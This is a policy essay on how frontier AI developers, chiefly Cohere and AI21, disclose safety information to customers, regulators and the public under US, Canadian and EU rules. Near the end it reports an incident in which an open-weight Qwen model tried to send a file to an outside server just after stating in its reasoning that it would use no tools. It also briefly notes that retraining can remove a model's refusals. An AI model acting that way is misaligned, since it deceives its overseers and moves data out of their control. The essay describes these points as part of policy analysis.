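California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

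| Duty under SB 53 | Below 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, with a summary of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
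| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |

If Cohere trained Command A+ on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 1.5% of California's threshold. Cohere would have needed about 670 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it is almost certainly not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

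Its revenue is getting closer to the limit, though. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* cites an investor memo, obtained by CNBC, that put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million in 2025. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a full year. Cohere has since announced growth of more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, as Dina reported, but not the amount. Asplund, in *Cohere at $150M ARR*, gave Sacra's estimate of $150 million for October 2025, which would imply:

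$150 million × 2.65 ≈ $400 million

The investor memo's figures lead to a similar estimate. Cohere reportedly grew by more than 50% a quarter during 2025. If its recurring revenue was $240 million at the end of December, it was at most $160 million at the end of September. Multiplying $160 million by 2.65 gives about $425 million.

California counts revenue from a whole calendar year, which is lower than annual recurring revenue when a company is growing as fast as Cohere. Cohere's 2025 revenue was almost certainly below $240 million, and its 2026 revenue will probably be below California's $500 million limit. If growth continues, Cohere could pass the limit in 2027 and meet the revenue test from 2028.

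An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Aleph Alpha's revenue would therefore count once Cohere owned it. Schwarz Group's much larger retail revenue would count only if Schwarz controlled Cohere. Schwarz's $600 million investment equals about 2.4% of Cohere's target valuation, although Schwarz may also have received shares in return for its stake in Aleph Alpha.

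Cohere could also reach the compute threshold within a few years. As a condition of the Canadian government's investment, the company will commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 29,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 100 days, and newer chips would take less time.

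If Cohere passed only the compute threshold, it would have to publish little more than it does now. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must publish a report with details including a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output and the intended uses. Cohere already publishes most of this for Command A+. It would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments only if its revenue also passed $500 million. It would then also need to explain the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, but its current framework has no such thresholds.

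New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and New York has already opened registration for them, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Illinois law would cover Command A+ only if its compute threshold were about 67 times lower than California's.

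If a customer told Cohere that a privately deployed Cohere model had helped someone plan an attack on a city's water supply, these laws would not require Cohere to tell any of the three states. Cohere also does not have to send them its safety evaluations or explain why it hasn't published them. Even if California received an incident report, it would not make the report public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

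The compute thresholds sensibly spare small companies from reporting and focus officials' attention on the most capable models. But compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount. A model below the threshold in 2027 may do things that required a much larger model when California passed the law.

### Voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Cohere and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Another four joined later, but AI21 did not. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and METR counted 12 companies, including Cohere, that had done so by December 2025.

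The Seoul commitments also cover information that companies keep from the public. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with trusted bodies, including its home government (Canada's, for Cohere), "as appropriate". The commitments set no deadline and list no documents, and no authority checks whether a company has shared anything.

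Cohere linked its framework to the Seoul commitments and included a section on transparency, but its announcement does not mention giving confidential test results to a government. Cohere also wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks", so it may have few results to share on subjects such as biological weapons. However, a confidential exchange would not normally be made public, so Canadian officials may have seen more than is publicly known.

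Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Under the code, developers of systems available to the public should describe their training data, publish information on the systems' capabilities and limits, and explain how they dealt with risks. They should also arrange outside audits before release. A company can describe its safeguards without reporting how often they fail, and the code does not require it to send the audits or any test results to the government. These commitments apply more clearly to Command A+, which anyone can download, than to a custom model that Cohere builds for one bank.

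In November 2026 Cohere joined a newer agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with nine other AI companies and the leaders of six countries, including Canada and France. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. It isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. Cohere could also argue that Command A+ is not a frontier model, although it uses the word "frontier" for its own safety framework.

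If Cohere kept the promise on testing, governments could learn a good deal. An independent tester could measure how much Command A+ helps with a cyberattack, and would already have access because the model is free to download. Cohere's help would matter more for testing models it has not released and for learning about failures its customers have reported.

### The safety institutes

Canada and the United Kingdom each have a public institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Neither can compel Cohere to hand over a model or a document. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes the Canadian institute's goal as advancing the science of AI safety so that governments can "understand and act on" the risks.

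Cohere announced partnerships with the Canadian and UK governments in June 2025. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that the Canadian partnership included research with Canada's AI safety institute. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no published agreement for the institute to test Cohere's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement in August 2024 that gave the US AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release.

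In the UK government's public *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work together on AI security, which "may include exploring research collaborations" with the UK's AI Security Institute on subjects such as model capabilities, risks and technical safeguards. The memorandum isn't legally binding and doesn't commit Cohere to provide a model for testing. It makes a firmer promise of access to Cohere's latest models, but that access is for researchers on government fellowships.

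The UK and Canada could share their findings with each other. The two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026, with more emphasis on sharing information about frontier AI risks. They will also explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They would learn about Cohere this way only if one of their institutes had tested its models or received its results.

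Canada has gained more influence over Cohere by agreeing to invest up to C$1.6 billion, which would buy about 4.5% of the company at the target valuation. In return, Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs, keep its headquarters in Canada and continue working with the safety institute. The government will pay in stages, with regular reporting on Cohere's progress, so it could ask what the work with the institute had produced before making the next payment. The Prime Minister gave only jobs and investment as examples of what the reports would cover, and did not promise to publish the reports.

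The investment also creates a conflict of interest. When Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it, he said it was "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". The safety institute belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a department whose job includes promoting Canadian industry. A bad test result could lower the value of the government's shares and embarrass ministers who had praised the company. This doesn't show that officials would hide such a result, but the institute's work on Cohere would be more credible if the institute published its methods and findings.

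### What US agencies can inspect

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services for US government agencies. Its High level is for systems where a breach could do severe damage, such as those used in law enforcement or emergency services. This level involves more than 400 security controls.

Cohere reached this level in May 2026 through Second Front, which runs other companies' software on a platform called Game Warden. Second Front already had a High authorisation for the platform, so by putting its models there, Cohere could rely on many of the platform's controls, such as those on physical access and network monitoring. Second Front (2026) announced that Cohere was listed in under 90 days without an agency sponsor, whereas the traditional process can take years.

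Second Front had already done much of the work, so the short time isn't a warning sign in itself. But an agency should find out which controls Second Front handles, which Cohere handles, and which the agency must handle itself. For example, Second Front may protect the servers while the agency decides which employees can put criminal records into a prompt.

An agency can ask for the authorisation package, a set of confidential documents on the service that includes a detailed security plan, an independent assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses with a repair date for each. The agency also gets regular updates after it starts using the service, so it can follow how the vendor is dealing with those weaknesses. Most private customers see less. A bank with a SOC 2 report, for example, learns which controls failed during a past period.

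Like a SOC 2 report, the package is about security, so an assessor would not test whether the model invents a criminal record when it summarises a case.

FedRAMP has also changed what outsiders can see. Under a data-sharing standard introduced in 2025, a vendor must publish a description of its service, a list of the parts the authorisation covers, a summary of customers' responsibilities, and instructions for requesting the full package. It must give agencies the package itself through a trust portal, and may publish more of it if that wouldn't help an attacker. FedRAMP wrote the standard for 20x, its newer and more automated route, and at first made it optional for services authorised under the older process.

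A journalist could use the public part to check an advertising claim, but would not see the assessor's findings. If Cohere's agent platform, North, was not on the list of covered services, an agency could not rely on the authorisation for it. Second Front described North as "coming soon" in May.

### What US agencies must ask about the model

A separate US rule covers how language models behave. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral.

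Before buying a language model, an agency must get at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The card should cover the model's training, its known risks and the measures against them, and its test scores. An agency that needs more can ask about hidden instructions to the model, content filters, tests for political bias, and changes another company has made to the model. It should avoid demanding highly sensitive technical material such as the model's parameters.

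The memorandum therefore makes the model card, originally meant for the public, part of a government purchase. Cohere already has a usage policy, technical documentation and an address for reporting violations. Its model card for Command A+ would be the weakest part of its submission, because it contains no safety results. An agency could refuse the card until Cohere added some.

The agency would not necessarily learn from that how often the model helps with weapons or fraud. The memorandum is mainly about factual accuracy and political bias, so a vendor could satisfy it with scores on those. The agency would also have to check that the card describes the right model, because Second Front announced that Cohere's "generative and search AI models" were available without naming versions.

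The memorandum would allow Cohere to seek federal contracts either by improving its public model card or by sending the agency a longer private version. Improving the public card would also benefit other readers. Outsiders could request the private version under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the law lets agencies withhold confidential business information.

### Canada as a customer

Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025 to explore using AI across the federal government. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions better public services and exports, but no exchange of safety test results. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* quotes a spokesperson for the AI minister as saying that considering Canadian technology for public use "helps build their global credibility".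 McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* that Québec later signed its own agreement to explore AI in its public service.

The public can learn little about what Cohere disclosed from exploratory agreements like these, but might learn more from a signed contract. Federal departments publish basic details of contracts worth more than C$10,000, usually the supplier, the value and a short description. Anyone in Canada can then request the contract and the vendor's security answers under the Access to Information Act. The department must normally withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information that the supplier has consistently treated as such. A requester might therefore learn that Cohere supplied a test report but receive it with the pages blacked out.

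Canada has a stronger rule for software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must assess the system's likely effects and publish the result. If the system uses a vendor's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so.

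Suppose a department used a Cohere model to summarise benefit applications, and applicants complained that the summaries left out their medical evidence. The department could test the version it had used and publish the results, subject to its duty to protect Cohere's confidential information. The directive would not give it that right if employees used the same model only to draft emails.

### Bank supervisors

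Bank supervisors rarely regulate AI developers directly, but they can question a bank about any supplier it depends on. Cohere's customers include RBC and TD, two of Canada's largest banks, so questioning banks may be one of the most effective ways for a government to learn about Cohere's models.

Since January 2025, banks in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the risks of relying on technology, including technology from other companies. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to its supervisor. If many banks listed Cohere, supervisors could see that a single fault might affect all of them.

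When a supplier supports a critical or important function at a bank, DORA requires the contract to make the supplier tell the bank about developments that could seriously affect the service. The contract must also give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the supervisor the right to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. Cohere's standard terms for its hosted service contain no such right, so a bank in Frankfurt would need to add one before using the service for an important function.

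Whether an assistant counts as critical depends on what the bank uses it for. An assistant that summarises every loan application might count if the bank could not process loans without it, while one that suggests wording for internal emails probably does not. A private deployment makes this harder to judge, because Cohere may supply only the software and updates while the bank runs the service itself.

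EU supervisors can also directly oversee technology companies that a large part of the financial system relies on. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Cohere or AI21. A bank that used Cohere's models through one of those clouds would have a supplier under direct supervision, but supervisors mainly check whether the supplier's systems are secure and reliable, not what a model writes.

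Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The guideline explicitly includes AI, and a bank remains responsible for a model it bought from someone else. Banks must keep a list of their models, rate each one's risk, have people who didn't develop the model review it, and monitor it after launch. Riskier models need closer checks.

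E-23 comes much closer to a safety evaluation than DORA does, because a reviewer has to judge whether the model's answers are good enough for their purpose. But E-23 applies to the bank and doesn't give OSFI power over Cohere. The right to audit a supplier comes from the contract, and OSFI sets out what it expects of that contract in a separate guideline on outside suppliers, B-10.

### One request, from supervisor to vendor

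Suppose in June 2027 OSFI reviews how a Canadian bank uses AI in lending. The bank runs a Cohere model on its own servers to summarise loan files. An OSFI examiner picks this one from the bank's list of models and asks for its approval file.

The file contains the bank's test of 300 summaries, along with Cohere's SOC 2 report, security questionnaire answers and public documents. The examiner notices that the bank installed a new version of the model in April but tested the old one. She asks for evidence that the new version does not leave out debts more often than the old one.

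The bank has a month to answer. Its staff first repeat the 300-file test, which they can do without Cohere's help. They find four serious omissions, up from none in the old version. They then ask Cohere what changed, whether its own tests showed a decline, and whether other customers have reported the same problem.

What happens next depends largely on the contract. If the bank negotiated access to safety evaluations, Cohere has to provide them. If it has just a general right to audit, Cohere might reply that this covers only security controls. If it has neither, the bank can still say it may have to stop using the model, and Cohere might answer to keep a valuable customer.

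Suppose Cohere sends the bank a confidential four-page summary showing that the new version writes shorter summaries and did slightly worse on long documents. Cohere removes another customer's name but confirms one similar complaint. The bank tells Cohere that OSFI has asked for the document and passes it on to OSFI. If Cohere had refused to send the document, the bank would have had to report that it couldn't explain the decline.

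The examiner can't order Cohere to repair the model or warn its other customers, but she can press the bank to return to the old version, or to have loan officers read every original file until the bank can show that the new version is reliable. Because the bank pays Cohere, her demand may still lead to a better model.

OSFI also supervises other banks that may use the same version. It could ask them to run a similar test without revealing where it found the problem. The first bank could not easily warn them, because Cohere's summary is confidential and Canadian law restricts what banks may disclose about their supervision. OSFI must also keep the information it collects confidential, so the public would probably never see the four pages.

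Like the bank, the examiner mainly looks for dangers to the bank and its customers, so she has little reason to ask whether someone who downloads Command A+ at home could use it to write malware.

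## Can disclosure to customers replace disclosure to the public?

Customers can learn much more than the public about Cohere's security, but there is little evidence that they learn more about how its models behave. The table covers Command A+ and the systems around it, as of 6 December 2026. "Known" means published documents contain the information, at least in outline, and "on request" means the reader has some way to ask for it. "No evidence" means published documents show neither, though Cohere may share the information privately.

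| Information | Customer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Known, details on request | Known, details on request | Known |
| Data handling | Known, details on request | Known | Known |
| Safety evaluations | On request | On request, through a customer | No evidence |
| Severe misuse tests | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Incidents involving harmful answers | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
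| Training data | Known | Known, details possibly on request | Known |

The details on request include Cohere's SOC 2 report and data processing addendum, both under NDA.

The entry for safety evaluations is weaker than it looks, because Cohere doesn't promise to give customers the results of the tests it ran before launch. In its framework, it offers only to run new tests with customers who ask, which it calls "supplementary assurance evaluations or testing". A supervisor who asked a bank using Cohere's models for evidence would get only what the bank had.

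Cohere lists two controls relevant to incidents on its Trust Center. It passes on "critical information" to outside parties "as applicable", and it keeps a confidential channel for reporting concerns. Cohere doesn't explain whether critical information would include a report that the model had helped another customer's employee launder money.

### The argument for telling only customers

Cohere's framework lists evaluation results among the things the company publishes, and Cohere does not argue that safety results should stay private. But it appears to have published no evaluation results for Command A+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index reports that one company said the index's kind of transparency didn't suit vendors that sell to enterprises. A vendor could defend that position with four claims.

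Publishing a model's safety results would do some harm and hardly any good if all of the following assumptions are true. The business that buys the model bears most of the risk if the model goes wrong, can refuse to buy until it sees good evidence, and employs people who can judge that evidence. Outsiders face little danger because employers control how their staff use the model. Publication would help attackers and competitors.

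### Who gets hurt when a model fails?

If a bank makes a bad loan because of a model's faulty summary, the bank bears the loss. Under Cohere's standard terms it could recover little or nothing, and its banking supervisor would hold it responsible for the model. Many other customers work in regulated industries, and Cohere writes that they "expect and require providers to meet high standards for safety and security".

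Cohere's examples weaken the claim, though. All four harms it rates in the framework can affect people other than the buyer. A biased résumé summary could keep an applicant from getting a job, insecure code can expose the buyer's clients, and the victims of malware may have no connection with the buyer.

The law can make buyers liable for some of these harms. Cohere notes that its customers may have a legal duty not to discriminate, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to ask how the model treats different groups. That reason is weaker when victims seldom find out, and few applicants know that software summarised their résumés. Suppose a biased summary costs an applicant $10,000, and one such applicant in 100 discovers the bias and wins full compensation. The employer's expected cost is $100 per biased summary, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing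 a $10,000 loss.

The claim that disclosure to customers can replace disclosure to the public is most convincing for mistakes that cost the buyer money and eventually show up in its accounts, such as a debt missing from a loan file.

### Can buyers get good evidence and judge it?

A large buyer such as a bank can get some evidence privately because it has lawyers and security staff and can take its business elsewhere. Cohere promises to support customers who want to run their own tests before they launch a product. It also relies on private evidence as a buyer. According to its Trust Center, Cohere collects and reviews its suppliers' SOC 2 reports, or an equivalent, at least once a year.

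Economic theory gives some support to the claim that disclosure to customers can replace disclosure to the public. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed why sellers may reveal the quality of their products even when no law requires it. In a simple example, five vendors have models that give harmful answers 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie.

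If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 6%. The vendors at 2% and 4% look worse than they are, so they disclose their results. Buyers now assume that the three silent vendors average 8%, so the vendor at 6% has a reason to disclose too. The remaining two average 9%, so the vendor at 8% also discloses. The vendor at 10% has nothing to gain by revealing its rate, but buyers can work it out from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

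The example doesn't require publication. The bank could ask all five vendors for their rates under NDA and treat any refusal as bad news.

However, the market for language models doesn't meet the theory's conditions, one of which is that buyers know the vendor has a result. Cohere's policy is to test every model's safety before launch, so a buyer can assume that it has some results for Command A+. But Cohere concentrates on risks it can observe today, so it may have no result on biological weapons. If a vendor doesn't disclose a result, a buyer can't tell from that alone whether the vendor got a bad result or never ran the test, so a vendor that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

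Buyers also need results they can compare. Cohere used its own prompts to test Command A, while the safety company Enkrypt used different ones to test AI21's Jamba, so nobody can rank the two models by those scores.

For disclosure to customers to replace disclosure to the public, buyers also have to penalise vendors that withhold information. Most security questionnaires don't cover test results on a model's behaviour. The GovAI FactSheet does, yet more than half of the completed forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied contained no performance results. The vendors that left them out evidently didn't expect public agencies to assume the results were bad.

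If buyers of Command A+ reasoned as the theory predicts, they would take the missing safety results as a sign that the model did badly. That conclusion would be unfair without more evidence, because Cohere may have shown the results to customers privately, or may just not have written a technical report. But Cohere doesn't seem to have lost much business by not publishing the results, since by October 2026 it had 20 times as many customers as a year earlier.

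A small buyer, such as a ten-person clinic, probably has nobody who can interpret a safety evaluation, and it spends too little to insist on seeing one. If Cohere published its results, the clinic could benefit from the questions that banks, journalists and competitors asked about those results.

### Why buyers won't pay to protect strangers

Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay for information about harm to other people. Suppose a thorough test of whether a model helps criminals write malware costs $600,000. The vendor has 300 customers, and each would pay $500 for the result, mainly to avoid embarrassment:

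300 × $500 = $150,000

The vendor would lose $450,000 by running the test. If the result led to safeguards that saved other people $10 million, the test would clearly be worth running, but the people who would benefit aren't customers and have no way to pay for it.

Unravelling can't solve the problem of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a deal, because it only brings out facts that buyers care about. The theory fits the table reasonably well. The rows for security and data handling, which buyers care about, are the fullest, while the row for severe misuse, which mostly hurts people outside the deal, is empty.

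Private disclosure can also raise the total cost of testing. If 300 customers each paid for their own test of the same malware risk, they would be buying nearly the same information 300 times. The bank's test on its own loan files would involve less duplication, since nobody else has those files.

### Command A+ outside the workplace

Cohere assumes that employers will prevent misuse, which is sensible for a bank that keeps logs. But anyone can download Command A+, including people with no employer monitoring them.

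Hugging Face counted 86,408 monthly downloads of one version of the model, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*. The model has fewer users than that, since one company's servers can download the same files many times, but a dangerous user needs only one copy. Some users may not even need their own hardware, because the version's model card links to a web page where visitors can try the model before downloading it.

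Many of Cohere's safeguards aren't included when someone downloads a model. For deployed models, Cohere lists measures such as blocklists, software that detects unsafe answers, and human reviewers. A person who runs the model at home can leave all of these out, and then the only safeguard left to get past is the model's own training.

That training can change too. AI21 Labs publishes instructions for retraining its Jamba Mini model on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so that businesses can adapt it to their work. Somebody could use the same technique to teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Command A+ has about four times as many parameters as Jamba Mini, so retraining it would take more hardware, but a determined group could rent that hardware. A test of the original model may therefore understate how much a retrained version could help such a group.

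Because Command A+ is open, outsiders can test it without Cohere's permission, and their results would be more credible than Cohere's own. Cohere could therefore argue that openness solves the problem it creates. This is a good argument in principle, but it works only if outsiders run the tests.

A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no outside safety test of Command A+. The search did not cover the rest of the web, so there may be one on a blog or a leaderboard. Cohere writes that it submits its public models to public benchmarks and exercises in which people attack them. The one outside study described earlier in detail looked at how the model works internally, not whether it helps with harmful requests.

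Cohere has itself shown what an outside test can find. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a test of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models in a closed environment. The model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage site in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells itself as a safer choice for governments, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing the incident. A single incident also doesn't show how often the model behaves that way. Still, a company that runs the model on its own servers would want to know about it, and Alibaba might not have told it. The incident also weakens the idea that workplace controls are enough, because the model misbehaved without a malicious employee.

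In the same post, Cohere criticised closed models whose users have to "take the vendor's word that the model is safe". Users of Command A+ can at least examine the model. But those who can't run their own tests still have to take Cohere's word, and Cohere hasn't given them any figures for this model.

Outside testers probably won't fill the gap alone. They have limited time and tend to choose popular or controversial models. Chinese models are an obvious target because they accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to a Hugging Face figure that Cohere cited. Command A+ attracts less attention. Outsiders also usually start after the release, when nobody can recall downloaded copies. Only Cohere, or a tester it invites, can find a serious problem in time to delay the launch.

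### What would publication give away?

Vendors have good reason to delay publishing working jailbreaks and unfixed weaknesses, and to keep their test prompts secret. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A model might then score well because it has seen the questions, and the vendor would have to write new ones.

None of these reasons applies to an overall failure rate, which is of little use to criminals or competitors. Cohere published Command A's scores in 2025, including some where a competitor did better, and its business still grew quickly.

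Bad publicity is a more realistic worry. A journalist could turn a 2% failure rate into a headline without mentioning that a competitor that published nothing had a rate of 10%. A person harmed by the model could also use the figure in court to show that Cohere knew about the problem. Keeping the figure private offers limited protection against this, because courts can often order companies to hand over internal documents.

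The first vendor to publish takes most of this risk, which is an argument for making all vendors publish at the same time.

Even full security audits can be public. Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) is on the open web and covers the forum software company's security controls from June 2025 to May 2026. METR has also posted an accountant's report on one of its own systems, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). It covers only the design of the controls on 1 August 2025, so it contains less sensitive information than a Type 2 report.

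The two examples show that confidentiality is partly a choice, but they can't prove that publication is safe for everyone. Cohere holds more valuable secrets than a forum company, including the parameters of unreleased models, but it could at least consider publishing a SOC 3 report.

### The comparison with securities law

Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, a listed company that gives important unpublished information to an analyst or a big investor generally has to give it to the public too. If the company discloses the information intentionally, it must tell everyone at the same time. Before the rule, some companies warned selected analysts about bad results, and the analysts' clients could sell their shares before anyone else knew.

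A similar rule for AI might require Cohere to publish any safety result it gives to a bank. The comparison has serious problems, though the rule has some initial appeal because Cohere would already have done the work.

Investors trade with one another, so one who knows about bad results can sell overpriced shares to one who doesn't. A bank that knows a model's error rate doesn't normally profit from a hospital's ignorance of it. The best argument for publishing safety results is that the model may hurt people who aren't customers, a risk Regulation FD doesn't address.

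Regulation FD also exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Cohere's customers agree to this when they sign an NDA, so a rule closely modeled on Regulation FD would barely affect private disclosure to them. Regulation FD is also aimed at disclosures to investors and market professionals, not at ordinary conversations with customers.

A stricter version without the exception could reduce disclosure. Regulation FD lets a company stay silent, so a vendor could comply with a similar rule by telling nobody. The bank might then lose access to the penetration test report, and the public still wouldn't see it. Securities law reduces this risk with separate rules that require listed companies to publish regular reports. AI vendors of Cohere's size have no equivalent duty to publish safety results.

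Car recalls are a better comparison for incidents. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect has to tell the regulator and the cars' owners, whether or not the owners ask. It can't tell only the taxi company that buys the most cars, because faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians. A similar duty would be hard to apply to downloaded AI models because Cohere doesn't know who has them, but the company could post a notice on the model card.

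### What happened to AI21's documents?

Disclosure to customers also works only while the vendor has customers. CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that AI21 decided in May 2026 to stop selling its models separately, so its documents are a useful test of which disclosures remain available after such a change.

Much of the public material was still online months later. A copy of AI21 Labs' documentation from 26 July includes its page on the Jamba models, and the documentation site was up on 5 September. The model card for the first version, *Jamba v0.1*, was on Hugging Face at the end of May.

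Other organisations also hold part of the record, so AI21 couldn't easily withdraw all of it even if it wanted to. Stanford still has AI21's 2024 answers about its older Jurassic-2 model, and the OECD has the company's answers about risk management. NVIDIA's *Jamba 1.5 mini*, in a copy from 3 July 2026, still offered a trial of that model nearly 14 months after AI21 deprecated it. Anyone who tries it can look up the safety scores that AI21 and Enkrypt published for it in April 2025.

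However, the public documents have become outdated. On 5 September, the latest entry in AI21's release notes was from December 2025, so the notes didn't cover the two Jamba2 models from January 2026. The 2025 entries for Jamba 1.6, Jamba 1.7 and Jamba Reasoning 3B describe speed and quality but give no safety results.

Much less is known about the private documents. A copy of AI21's Jamba page from 25 May 2026 linked to its Trust Center, but searches in December found no copy of that portal. AI21 may still release reports there to anyone who asks. If so, the newest SOC 2 report may focus on Maestro, the product AI21 still sells.

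Existing customers may still have the reports they received, but their NDAs would normally prohibit sharing them. Someone who downloads Jamba today has no contract with AI21 and may have nobody to ask.

AI21 Labs is still operating. Founders Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen discussed its future in *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour* (Gilad, 2026), a Hebrew interview that the newspaper Globes published on 5 November. By then the company had changed its business focus four times, and the third founder, Amnon Shashua, had left. A customer who expects to run a model for five years should therefore ask at the start for copies of the safety evidence and the right to keep them.

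A yearly audit or questionnaire could completely miss a short-lived model. AI21, for example, released Jamba 1.6 on 6 March 2025 and deprecated it on 3 August, 150 days later. If a vendor published a dated result for each version, later readers could at least see which model it tested.

### Three ways to publish more

Vendors could publish much more without opening every private document. The table compares three ways of doing it.

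| Remedy | What the public would learn | What would stay private | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of private reports | The version tested, the method and the overall results | Prompts, unfixed weaknesses and customers' names | Staff time for each release, and possible bad publicity |
| Published questionnaire answers | What tests and procedures the vendor says it has | The evidence behind the answers | Very little, since the answers often exist already |
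| Outside audits with a public opinion | Whether an independent tester confirms the vendor's results | Prompts and detailed records | The auditor's fee, and the work of agreeing on standards |

Public security summaries already exist. Salesforce has one for Qualified, an AI product for sales teams, but like the summary for OpenAI, it leaves out what the penetration testers found. To learn how the company fixes weaknesses, readers need the SOC 2 report. Cisco's *Trust Portal* similarly lists a letter confirming a penetration test.

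A safety summary would need to contain more than that. Knowing that Cohere had tested Command A+ for help with money laundering would be of little use without the results. The summary could fit on one page and list the exact model version, the date, who ran the test, the number of prompts and the failure rate for each kind of harm. If the model gave useful help on 10 of 500 questions, the summary should include both numbers. Readers could then calculate that the measured rate was 2% and the true rate for similar questions was probably between about 1% and 4%.

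Cohere could keep the test questions secret. The main weakness is that it would still choose the questions and mark the answers, so it could make the test too easy.

Publishing questionnaire answers would take the least effort and probably reveal the least. When the OECD asked AI21 whether it used quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, the company's published response said it used both. That answer is of little use to a buyer. Vendors may also write more cautiously when competitors can read their answers. Publication would mainly help small buyers, who could compare vendors without sending out their own questionnaires, and it would let former employees or customers spot false answers.

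An outside audit could address the problem of vendors evaluating their own models. The auditor would see the prompts, the answers and the vendor's records in confidence, then publish an opinion. The opinion would resemble a SOC 3 report, but would cover the model's behaviour. This approach would suit tests for severe misuse especially well, because publishing detailed results on weapons or malware could be dangerous.

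Audits would also be the most expensive of the three, and the vendor would usually choose and pay the auditor, as it does for SOC 2, so the problems with hurried and copied SOC 2 reports could easily recur. Auditors would need a standard to judge against. If they checked only that Cohere had followed its own procedures, the public would get another certificate about how the company is managed. The auditor's opinion should therefore include the main failure rates, even if it leaves out everything else.

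For ordinary harms such as biased or inaccurate outputs, a one-page public summary of the safety report seems the best place to start. It would be cheap, and large customers could still ask for the full report. Severe misuse is harder to address because the vendor's customers have little reason to pay for an audit that mainly protects other people. A government would probably have to require the audit or pay for it. Canada is in an unusually good position to require one because it is paying for its stake in Cohere in stages and could ask for a published audit of Command A+ before a later payment.
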